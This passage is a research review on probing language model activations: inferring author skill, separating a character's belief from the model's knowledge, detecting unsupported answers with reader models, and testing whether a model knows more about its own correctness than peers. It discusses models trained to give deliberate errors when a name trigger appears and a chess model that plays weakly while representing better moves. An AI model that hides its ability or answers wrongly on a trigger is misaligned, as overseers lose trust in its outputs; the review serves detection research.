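Random moves look like the play of very weak players, and a model trained to continue game records should expect more weak moves to follow. The skill probe supported this explanation, classifying 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts as low-skill. Adding the vector restored much of the larger model's strength. The vector did not change the model's weights, so the model must already have been able to play better than it did. The skill a model attributes to the players can therefore differ from its own ability.

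The probe's accuracy on strong players supports the same conclusion. In a separate test, the larger model won 64% of its games against Stockfish set to about 1300 Elo, which suggests a rating near 1400. Yet its activations helped identify players above 2050. The activations reflected signs of skill that the model could not match in its own play, which may also be why adding the vector helped so little from the normal starting position.

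The results are weaker evidence about the skill of a real author. The 20 moves were random, so the "low skill" that the probe found there wasn't any player's. The probe also had only two labels, neither meant for random play. Karvonen reports results from the best settings found for each intervention, so the gains may be somewhat overstated, but the main result doesn't depend on their exact size.

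### Skill in writing

Essays by language learners offer a similar test in natural language, because teachers and examiners grade their authors' proficiency. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, collected 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on seven embedding models (language models adapted to summarise a text as a vector). The probes predicted each author's level on the European CEFR scale, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2.

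The agreement score is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large errors more than small ones. When the test essays came from the same nine corpora as the training essays, the probes averaged 0.587, which was 0.141 above a baseline that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words. On corpora not used in training, the probes averaged 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline on the same essays.

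The probes had apparently learned facts about each corpus, such as its topics and its mix of levels, that happened to predict the grades. Some of the drop may also come from differences in how the corpora assign grades. One averages the scores of three raters, another uses the level of the student's course, and a third converts volunteers' rankings into grades. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would not fully agree with any of them. In Karvonen's study, every game came from one website with one rating system, so the study did not test whether the chess probe works on games from other sources.

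A model can also estimate expertise from what people say about themselves. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, subtracted the average activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for claims of long experience. They then measured how far a user's message moved the activations along the resulting direction in two Gemma models and one Llama model. Users who gave a profession relevant to their question scored higher than users who gave an unrelated one.

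Pushing activations along this direction towards "expert" also made the models' answers harder to read, with longer words and sentences. In a test where the smaller Gemma model decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job, the same push raised the share it hired from 49.6% to 74.6%, and the opposite push lowered it to 24.8%.

However, the score changed when only the user's demographic description did. GPT-5 wrote all the questions, and Fuentes and Mueller attached different descriptions to the same ones, so any change in the score reflects the model's associations with the description rather than a real difference in expertise. The larger Gemma model gave high scores to users who called themselves low-income, Hispanic or Black, while the smaller one scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian ones. The researchers state that differences by gender and race were not significant,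 so the evidence for those is weak.

### A character's opinion

The search for a model's beliefs has sometimes found other people's instead. Supervised truth probes need labels, which researchers may not have for questions that people can't answer. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, tries to do without them. It takes each question with both possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, behave like those of a statement and its negation. Training minimises

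[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both conditions equally well. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the question contains the letter z, and the reverse otherwise. Both terms are then always zero, although the probe's output has nothing to do with cats. The property the method finds in practice depends on what stands out in the activations.

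They demonstrated this with film reviews, asking whether each was positive or negative. Before the question, they inserted a random opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, probes from contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but largely failed to predict the review's sentiment. Logistic regression trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations contained that information too.

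Farquhar and colleagues warn that they don't know whether this feature tracks Alice's beliefs. Each prompt ended with a candidate answer, "positive" or "negative", so a feature that detected whether this word matched the one in Alice's opinion would produce the same result. The prompts also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made an answer that agreed with hers the expected continuation, so the feature could instead be tracking how plausible the answer was.

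A second experiment avoided the matching word. The prompt began with examples in which Alice identified the topic of a text. She answered correctly unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. Nearly half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies, and the rest predicted the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer. The model's activations evidently encoded what Alice would answer, but her answer was again the likely next word.

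### A model trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on 12 sets of questions to separate a character's answer from the model's own knowledge. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

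Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's, where the model repeats Bob's errors. The probes still mostly gave the correct answers, especially in the middle layers, which suggests they had learned to detect information about the correct answer rather than about the model's upcoming output. In later layers, they sometimes predicted Bob's errors instead.

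The hardest test trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's difficult ones. The best method averaged an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores.

Plausibility, meaning how expected an answer is, can't explain this result, because fine-tuning had made the wrong answer the expected one. The activations contained the model's own knowledge while it was predicting someone else's error. This finding also fits the failures of unsupervised probes. Mallen and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions alone, but only 15% when the training data also included Bob's questions. With examples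 from both characters, the method had more than one consistent set of answers to find.

The design provides less evidence about how a model infers beliefs from text, because the models learned Bob's errors from thousands of labelled examples and his name alone was enough to trigger them. The fine-tuning also changed each model only slightly, so the original knowledge may have survived better than it would in a model that had learned to imitate Bob throughout its training.

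### Belief and reality in the same text

Ordinary text often states both a belief and the fact that contradicts it. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models with 7 billion or more parameters can report either colour when asked. The researchers reported where three families of models separate the belief from the fact.

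The researchers searched for small parts of the activations that change the answer when copied from one prompt to another. One such part holds the colour. Copying it from a prompt about a red cup into one about a blue cup changes the answer from blue to red. This part has nearly the same effect whether the question is about Anna's belief or the facts. When the researchers located it using one kind of question and tested it on the other, it kept 87% to 95% of its effect.

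A different part, at the end of the question, selects whose version of events the model reports. The researchers copied this part from a prompt about a different object and colour. The model then switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, or the reverse, in 100% of cases, and it never gave the colour from the other prompt. So the part determined which answer the model gave but did not contain the colour itself. Removing it from OLMo-2 reduced the model's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

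The researchers also distinguished beliefs that the text states from beliefs that a reader must infer. If the text says that Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue but did not see Ben paint it red, Carol should think it is blue. When the researchers changed whom Carol had seen, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. Its answers about stated beliefs hardly changed when they added a sentence about what the character could see. Yet largely the same part of the activations held the colour in both cases, so the model stores inferred and stated beliefs in a similar way.

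These results are more precise than those from probes. A linear probe on the colour words could tell perfectly whether each came from the belief clause or the reality clause. The part of the activation that controlled the answer at that position did not distinguish them, although a researcher with only the probe might conclude that the model keeps belief and reality apart there. When a question specified neither Anna's view nor the facts, the models usually gave the real colour. A probe might therefore find mainly the facts when nothing in the text calls for a character's view.

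The tests used a few sentence patterns and mostly colours, and one secondary control failed on the Qwen models. They also concern Anna's belief, which the text states or implies, rather than the belief of the person who wrote the sentence, who knows that the cup is red.

### Author attributes in descriptions of activations

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in English instead of testing them for one property at a time. It consists of two models, both adapted from the one under study. The first receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a good description must contain the information in the vector.

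Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used this method on three attributes of authors that might help a model predict their words. They took 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 excerpts from books written in three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by speakers of nine native languages. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the attribute. Qwen3-8B then guessed each attribute, once from the text and once from descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

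Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen has knowledge about authors that it can't report when asked. But its activations may not contain any information that is missing from the text. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen, so the text contained clues to an author's background that Qwen's direct answers used poorly.

It is also uncertain where the descriptions get their information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods of putting activations into words, using questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method averaged 64% correct answers, the same as when the model was given only the original text. Li and colleagues could also reconstruct the text from the activations and answer most types of question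 about as well from the reconstruction. When the describing model contained information that the model under study lacked, it often gave that information as the answer.

This objection applies only partly to Bazzani and Mossing's result, because Qwen did worse with the full text than with the descriptions. But the describing model had extra training. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, such models usually first learn to imitate Claude's summaries of the preceding text. In this case, a Claude model had listed the two or three features of each text most useful for predicting what came next. The describing model may have learned from these lists to mention an author's background, including when it could recover the clues from the activations. A version of Qwen trained to write the same summaries directly from text would be a fairer comparison.

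Descriptions can still depend on more than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one describing model to three fine-tuned copies of the same base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The descriptions differed even though the copies read the same text, so the differences must have come from the copies' activations. The differences concerned what each copy had learned, not the text's author.

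### Knowledge the author never expressed

Some of these experiments concern beliefs the text states, such as Alice's opinion of a film. Others concern beliefs or abilities the text implies, such as what Carol thinks about the cup or how well a chess player plays. In each case, the text supplies the evidence and the reader's knowledge helps interpret it. None of the experiments shows that activations contain knowledge that an author had but gave no sign of.

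An author can know far more than the text suggests. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves a human player of a given rating would make. The researchers used over a million positions in which the model blundered when set to a low rating but found the best move when set to a high one. They recorded the model's activations for each position at 11 rating levels, and trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece was under threat.

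The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Maia-2 therefore still represented the threats it ignored when imitating a weak player. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It reached 80.0% even when the new layer was trained only on activations at the highest rating. The activations behind the weak moves therefore contained nearly all the information needed for the strong ones.

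The layers were retrained on the correct moves, so they may have supplied some of the improvement themselves. But a layer trained on one concept usually made play worse on positions involving others, which suggests retraining did not simply improve play overall. The concepts also cover only what is currently on the board, and the study did not test long-term planning.

A second model that reads only the record of Maia-2's moves may detect that the queen was under threat and reasonably infer that the player is weak. As with the sentence about Sydney, the second model could not distinguish Maia-2, whose activations represented the threat, from a beginner who missed it and made the same moves. A longer record might reveal a difference, but Maia-2 learned to reproduce weak players' mistakes, and the better it does this, the smaller any difference will be.

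## Can a reader model detect that another model's answer is made up?

Language models sometimes make claims they have no basis for, which researchers call hallucinations. A reader model can detect many of these in another model's answers. If the reader also receives the document that the answer should follow, it can compare the two. For example, if a museum's web page gives the opening time as nine and the answer gives it as ten, the reader can find the mistake without knowing anything about the museum. Without the web page, the reader has to rely on whatever it learned about the museum in training.

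The correct label can also depend on whether a study tests for truth or for support from a document. If a document wrongly states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer "Canberra" is true but unsupported, while "Sydney" is false but supported. Many studies test for support because companies often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search, and want to catch claims that the documents don't contain.

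### A probe for unsupported answers

Rathmayr and colleagues built their Grounding Probe for this purpose. They used RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers by six language models from 2023. The models answered questions from given passages, summarised texts or turned structured data into prose, and human annotators marked the unsupported words. The detector works in five steps:

1. Join the passages, the question and the finished answer into one text, and run the reader model over it once. The reader generates nothing.
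2. Take the activations from a layer near the middle of the network, at the answer's tokens only, and average them into one vector.
3. Rescale each entry of the vector so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training answers.
4. Reduce the vector from its original 2,048 to 5,120 numbers to 512, using principal component analysis to keep the directions along which the training vectors vary most.
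5. Apply logistic regression to the result.

If x is the reduced vector, the last step computes

P(unsupported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Steps 3 and 4 are linear too, so the whole detector is a linear probe on the averaged activations.

The average leaves out the passages because activations there can't depend on an answer that comes later. The reduction to 512 numbers keeps the probe from memorising its training answers. Without it, the probe scored up to 0.9995 on those answers but only 0.786 to 0.851 on new ones. A stronger penalty on large weights worked equally well.

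Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 answers and tested it on 2,700 others, 34.9% of which contained something unsupported. The AUROC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the reader, 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B.

### Authors, tasks and new data

These scores combine answers by all six authors, which makes the test easier. GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3% of its answers and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so a detector could do fairly well just by recognising the author's style. The published error rates imply that ranking answers only by their author's error rate would give an AUROC of about 0.72. Ranking them only by task type would give about 0.73, because error rates range from 17.8% to 64.3% across the three tasks.

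The table therefore shows the 14-billion-parameter reader's AUROC for each author separately. For comparison, it includes LettuceDetect, an earlier detector by two of the same researchers. They fine-tuned a much smaller model on RAGTruth's annotations to mark unsupported words.

| Author | Answers with unsupported content | Grounding Probe | LettuceDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.767 |
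| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.731 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.882 |
| All six together | 34.9% | 0.894 | 0.864 |

The probe's score averages 0.857 over the six authors, so recognising the author explains only a small part of its success. The average over the three tasks is 0.859. Neither breakdown controls for author and task at once, so the score for one author on one task could be lower still. Answer length is a smaller concern. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing answers of similar length lowered the probe's score only from 0.894 to 0.881.

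A detector meant for many models also has to work on answers from models missing from its training data. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by retraining the probe without one model's answers and then testing it on those answers. With the amount of training data held constant, the average AUROC changed by at most 0.004. But in RAGTruth all six models answer from the same passages, so the probe had still seen the held-out model's passages with other models' answers. Removing those passages as well lowered the AUROC by 0.003 on average. A third control kept the model's answers in and changed only the amount of training data, which changed the AUROC by 0.001. The results varied between models, so Rathmayr and colleagues conclude only that leaving one out lowers the AUROC by no more than about 0.02. All six models are from the same year, and a current model's mistakes may look different.

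The probe did worse on HaluEval, a dataset it had not seen in training. It scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the weaker dialogue scores. But RAGTruth does contain summaries, so the probe must have learned something about its summaries or its annotators' habits that does not hold in HaluEval.

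### Probing the reader and asking it

Asking the reader model whether the answer is supported is simpler than using the probe, but it worked less well. Rathmayr and colleagues gave each of the four readers the same passages, question and answer, asked whether any part of the answer lacked support, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The AUROCs ranged from 0.418 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.728 for Qwen2.5 14B, and the probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher for every reader.

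The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The researchers used one prompt for all the models without adapting it to any of them, so Llama's 0.418 probably reflects an unsuitable prompt more than an inability to judge. They describe all these scores as lower bounds. The probe also learned from 15,090 labelled answers, while the prompted models saw no examples. Those labels could teach it what the annotators counted as an error and which kinds of answer tend to contain errors. LettuceDetect trained on the same labels without access to the large readers' activations and reached 0.864, so much of the probe's advantage over prompting may come from the labels.

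### Earlier detectors with a separate reader

Several groups had already probed a model other than the one that wrote the text, though Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that does so. In May 2026, five months before the Grounding Probe, Singh, Paudel and Roy ran seven small open models over other models' answers and their sources (*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*).

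The method computes eighteen features from each pass. Some features have a separate value for every layer or attention head, so the classifiers receive between 491 and 2,135 numbers. The two most useful features measure how strongly the attention heads draw on the source while processing the answer, and how widely they spread that attention. Together they account for over 88% of the feature importance in one component of the classifier. Other features include the reader's perplexity, the word overlap between answer and source, and the score of a separate hallucination detector, so the results don't come from activations alone.

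Singh and colleagues trained their general classifier on 72,135 samples from five datasets, and a second one on RAGTruth only. Each reader's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837, although the largest reader had eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest. The Grounding Probe's results also differed little between readers. Larger models should have a bigger advantage if the task required knowing many facts, so both results suggest that these detectors mainly compare the answer with the source.

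The proxy analyzers also transferred imperfectly to new data. All seven readers scored above 0.996 on HaluEval, which was part of their training data. On LLM-AggreFact, which the researchers kept out of training, their accuracy averaged over supported and unsupported claims was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for a dedicated verifier. Singh and colleagues attribute this to source length, since they cut sources to 1,200 characters in training and those in LLM-AggreFact average around 3,000. They also report similar scores for all six models that wrote the RAGTruth answers, but their data no longer included the models' names and they formed the groups artificially. That breakdown is therefore no evidence that the method works equally well for each model.

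A year earlier, *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) had used the term "observer" for this kind of reader. Its observers, mostly Gemma-2 models, read a news article followed by a summary, and a linear probe used their activations at the final full stop. The researchers created labelled data by having a GPT-4.1 model replace one sentence of each summary with either a faithful sentence or one containing an invented detail.

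They measured success with F1, computed from precision (the share of flagged texts that really contain an invention) and recall (the share of inventions that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The probe reached 0.97 and 0.99 on two news datasets. It did worse on short stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier fact, such as a man who has been bald for ten years going for a haircut. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a detector that flags every story, if half of them contain a contradiction. The 27-billion-parameter version reached 0.84. Size probably matters more here because the observer has to infer that a bald man doesn't need a haircut before it can detect the conflict.

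Two further results suggest that the probe may respond to new material in general, whether or not the source supports it. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it across a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring text was consistently repetitive. They also added the probe's direction to Gemma-2-2B's activations as it began to summarise articles. A strong push one way produced hallucinations in 86% of summaries. A strong push the other way lowered this to 35%, but 84% of the summaries it produced were repetitive. A model that repeats itself has fewer opportunities to invent anything, so the experiment can't show that the direction represents whether the source supports a claim.

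### Sampled and edited-in errors

O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that sentences a model invents on request may differ from its natural mistakes. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had tested how much such a difference matters in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023). They used three tasks in which Llama 2 13B had to stick to a source: summarising news, replying in a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of its attributes.

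For each task, the researchers collected two kinds of unsupported answers. Llama wrote the sampled answers, and at least two of three annotators had marked something in each as unsupported. The edited-in answers came from the tasks' reference answers. For the news task, people had altered the reference summaries to introduce errors. For the other two tasks, the researchers left the reference answer alone and changed the source, for example by deleting the restaurant's type from its list of attributes. In the edited-in sets for those two tasks, both the supported and unsupported answers were reference answers, so a detector could hardly separate them by style.

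The table gives the F1 of their best probes, which pool activations over the whole answer. The row for guessing shows the best F1 they achieved by flagging answers at random.

| Training errors | Test errors | News | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Sampled | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Edited-in | Sampled | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| None (guessing) | Sampled | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
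| Edited-in | Edited-in | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Sampled | Edited-in | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A probe trained on edited-in errors detected other edited-in errors very well. On errors that Llama had made by itself, the same probe was no better than guessing for restaurants and only slightly better for conversations. High scores on invented details, such as O'Neill and colleagues' 0.99, are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch errors a model makes by itself.

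Transfer in the other direction worked well for two tasks and failed for the news summaries. The F1 of 0.17 there is far below the 0.67 that flagging every answer would give, so the probe must have flagged very few of the altered summaries. Its threshold may have been wrong for them, since only 28% of the sampled summaries contained an error, compared with half of the altered ones. CH-Wang and colleagues also suspect that the two sets of annotators followed different instructions. Probes trained on one task generalised poorly to the other tasks.

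They also ran Llama 2 7B and 70B over the answers that the 13B model had written, and trained new probes on those readers' activations. The results did not differ significantly between the three sizes. This was a small part of the study, but it shows that researchers had probed separate readers for unsupported claims as early as 2023.

### Invented names and dates, with no document

A detector trained to check whether a source supports an answer is of limited use when there is no source, and a detector trained without sources also seems to be of limited use for checking support. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on up to 428,619 answers labelled only as correct or incorrect, with no passages. These probes scored 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, even though their training set was many times larger than the one with passages. The probes also differed in other settings, so the change of task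 may not explain the whole gap.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, studied invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. They asked five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for answers with as many specifics as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. The probes score every token, and each detail gets the highest score among its tokens.

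Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested it on the answers of the other four. The probe's AUROC on the other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. The source of the training text also mattered little. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

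Along with the probes, Obeso and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, small additions to the weights of the layers below the probe, so the readers could learn new ways of processing the text. The cross-author result therefore shows what a reader can learn to detect, which may be more than a probe could detect from the reader's original activations. In tests on each model's own answers, the adapters raised AUROC by about 0.04 over a plain linear probe.

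Model size mattered more here than in the comparisons with a source. Larger readers detected invented details better, whichever model had written them, and all readers did worse on larger authors' answers. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large author states correct but obscure facts, which a smaller reader can't distinguish from inventions because it never learned them. The reader's-knowledge explanation predicts these results, but they don't confirm it, because larger readers also had larger adapters and small authors may make more obvious mistakes.

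Asking the models worked badly in this task too. Each model saw its own answer again and judged whether a given sentence contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones. Unlike Rathmayr and colleagues, the researchers tried many prompts. They also fine-tuned the models on labelled examples of the question, which improved the judgments only marginally. A lack of labels therefore can't be the only reason probes do better than asking, at least for long answers.

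One reader model can check text from many other models, but a probe trained on one reader's activations doesn't work on another's. *CHORD* (2026) trained three published detectors on the activations of one 8-billion-parameter model and applied them to those of others. All three did well on the original model but performed close to chance on the others, whose activation vectors don't correspond to the original's dimension by dimension.

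### The author's uncertainty

A model often invents a date because it is unsure of the real one. A reader model could use that uncertainty to detect hallucinations, but only if something in the answer besides the date reflects it, such as a hedge or a vague phrase. The date "1987" alone doesn't show whether the model that wrote it gave it a probability of 30% or 99%.

But the reader can be uncertain about the date itself. When a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities, *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) suggests estimating them with an open "proxy" model such as LLaMA. The estimate is good only if the two models are unsure about the same things, as they often are with obscure facts.

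Several answers to the same question give better evidence than one. If the model that wrote them names a different year each time, their text alone shows that it is uncertain, and *SelfCheckGPT*'s main method measures such inconsistencies. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses multiple answers, but adds a separate reader. It teacher-forces three open models on 10 to 20 answers per question from GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek. The method ranked first or second among those compared in nearly all tests. Its success could therefore depend on the writing model's uncertainty, as shown by disagreement between answers. The Grounding Probe could not have used that disagreement, because it succeeded on single answers.

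The results for single answers also suggest that a reader model can detect many made-up claims without access to the writing model's internal uncertainty. In one test, Obeso and colleagues ran two probes on 224 answers by Llama 3.1 8B. The probe on that model's own activations scored 0.910, while the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, which had not written the answers, scored 0.933. The larger model's extra knowledge helped more than anything the smaller model's activations revealed about its own uncertainty.

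Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to remove the advantage of greater knowledge by using a smaller reader. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, read answers by Mistral 7B, and classifiers used its activations to try to find the token at which each unsupported passage began. Only 57 of 11,914 test tokens were starting points, so the study measured average precision over all thresholds, where guessing would score 0.005. The best classifier scored 0.242 with SmolLM2's activations and 0.221 with Mistral's own. But two of the five classifiers did better with Mistral's activations, and the researchers ran each classifier only once. The results are compatible with no difference between the readers or a modest advantage for either.

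An author model's activations may still contain extra information about whether it will answer correctly, but a detector can evidently achieve much of its accuracy without that information.

### Missing controls for plausibility

An invented detail may also be less expected than a true one. Testing this explanation requires measuring how well the reader's surprisal separates the same answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the perplexity that a second model assigns to an answer after the original prompt. Rathmayr and colleagues controlled for length but report no such baseline. Singh and colleagues combined perplexity with their other features in one classifier, so its separate contribution is unclear.

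The available comparisons mostly concern models that read their own answers. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, the average log-probability that Llama 2 13B gave its own answer had an F1 of 0.81 on conversations and 0.72 on restaurants, about the same as guessing, while the probes reached 0.94 and 0.90. In Obeso and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe scored 0.854 on long answers and perplexity scored 0.760. On short trivia answers, entropy scored higher than the linear probe, 0.938 to 0.918. Activations therefore seem to add information beyond the model's output probabilities for long or source-based answers, but for trivia the model's uncertainty at the answer can be enough. It is an open question whether the same holds when a model reads text it did not write.

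A surprisal baseline would need care when the reader has the source, because a good reader's surprisal already reflects a comparison with it. Suppose the museum's page lists an opening time of four in the morning. Without the page, "nine" is a more predictable answer than "four", but with the page in context, a good reader should assign "four" the higher probability. A useful experiment would therefore measure each answer's surprisal with and without the source, then compare supported and unsupported answers that match on both measures. If the probe still separated them, it would be tracking more than how predictable the words are. Without a source, the equivalent test would pair real people who have unusual names with invented people who have ordinary ones.

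## Does the model that wrote an answer know something a reader cannot see?

A model has privileged knowledge when its activations contain information about whether its answer is correct that another model's activations on the same input do not. For example, a model may be able to recall an obscure actor's birthplace because the fact appeared in its training data, and its activations may reflect that ability. A second model has different weights, so its activations on the same question may not show whether the first model can recall the birthplace.

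### A self-probe and a peer-probe

Researchers look for privileged knowledge by asking a target model many questions and marking each of its answers right or wrong. They then train probes to predict those marks. A self-probe uses the target's activations, and a peer-probe uses another model's activations on the same input. If the self-probe does better than every peer-probe, the target may have privileged knowledge.

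Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of this test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They fine-tuned two 12-billion-parameter models, which had the same design but different training data, to estimate their own chance of answering a trivia question correctly. Model A's average estimate was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. The estimates therefore reflected slightly more than how hard the questions were in general.

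They also trained each model to predict whether the other's answers were correct. Model B predicted the correctness of its own answers better than model A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted the correctness of A's answers equally well (0.863 for both).

### How agreement hides an advantage

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. It used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as both targets and peers. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The probes were logistic regressions on activations from every fifth layer, taken at the last token of each question.

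On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's did slightly better than the other models' on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting whether those models answered correctly. Gemma therefore seems to represent questions more usefully in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real effect. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. On those questions, any sign that the peer will succeed also predicts that the target will. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can hide an advantage in a set of 100 questions.

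| Outcome | Questions | Self-probe predicts correctly | Peer-probe predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 50 | 38 | 40 |
| Both models wrong | 30 | 23 | 24 |
| Only the target right | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Only the peer right | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 73 |

The two probes make the same number of correct predictions overall. The peer-probe is slightly better at identifying which questions are hard for both models, so it gets three more right among the first 80 questions. The self-probe gets three more right on the 20 questions where the models differ, with 12 correct predictions to the peer-probe's 9.

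### Facts and mathematics

Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes only on questions where the target and peer had opposite outcomes. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a peer-probe trained only on disagreements could have predicted the peer's outcome and reversed it.

The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best peer-probe, averaged over layers. These figures come from a stricter version of the test that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible peer.

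| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka, all | +0.017 | +0.002 | −0.005 |
| Mintaka, disagreements | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| TriviaQA, all | +0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 |
| TriviaQA, disagreements | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 |
| HotpotQA, all | +0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 |
| HotpotQA, disagreements | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| MATH, disagreements | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 |

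On the factual disagreements, the self-probe did better in all nine cases. Every difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, and seven remained significant with the larger peer included. Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage as about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best peer-probe's AUROC and a perfect score. If the peer-probe scores 0.50, a 5% advantage puts the self-probe at only 0.525.

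Neither kind of probe did well on these questions. The published figures imply that the self-probes scored about 0.50 to 0.57 and the best peer-probes about 0.48 to 0.56, whereas both scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on the full set of factual questions. The peer-probe is also at a disadvantage here, because it has learned to treat signs of the peer's success as signs of the target's, and on the disagreements the peer's outcome is always the opposite of the target's. The gap between the probes is still evidence of model-specific information, but part of that gap may exist because the peer's activations mislead the peer-probe, not because the target's activations add anything.

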